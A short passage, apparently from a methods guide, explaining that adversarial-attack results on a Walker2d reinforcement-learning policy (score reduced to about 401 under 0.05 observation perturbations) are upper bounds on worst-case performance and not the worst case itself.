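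Finally, the report must say whether each number is an upper or a lower bound. For the Walker2d policy with the smoothness penalty, an accurate statement would be: "An attacker who sees the true state and can change each of the 17 observed numbers by up to 0.05 at every step can reduce the interquartile mean score to about 401 or lower. This is the strongest result from 2,328 learned attackers, and we have no useful lower bound." Reporting 401 as the worst-case score would be wrong, because a stronger attack might reduce the score further.
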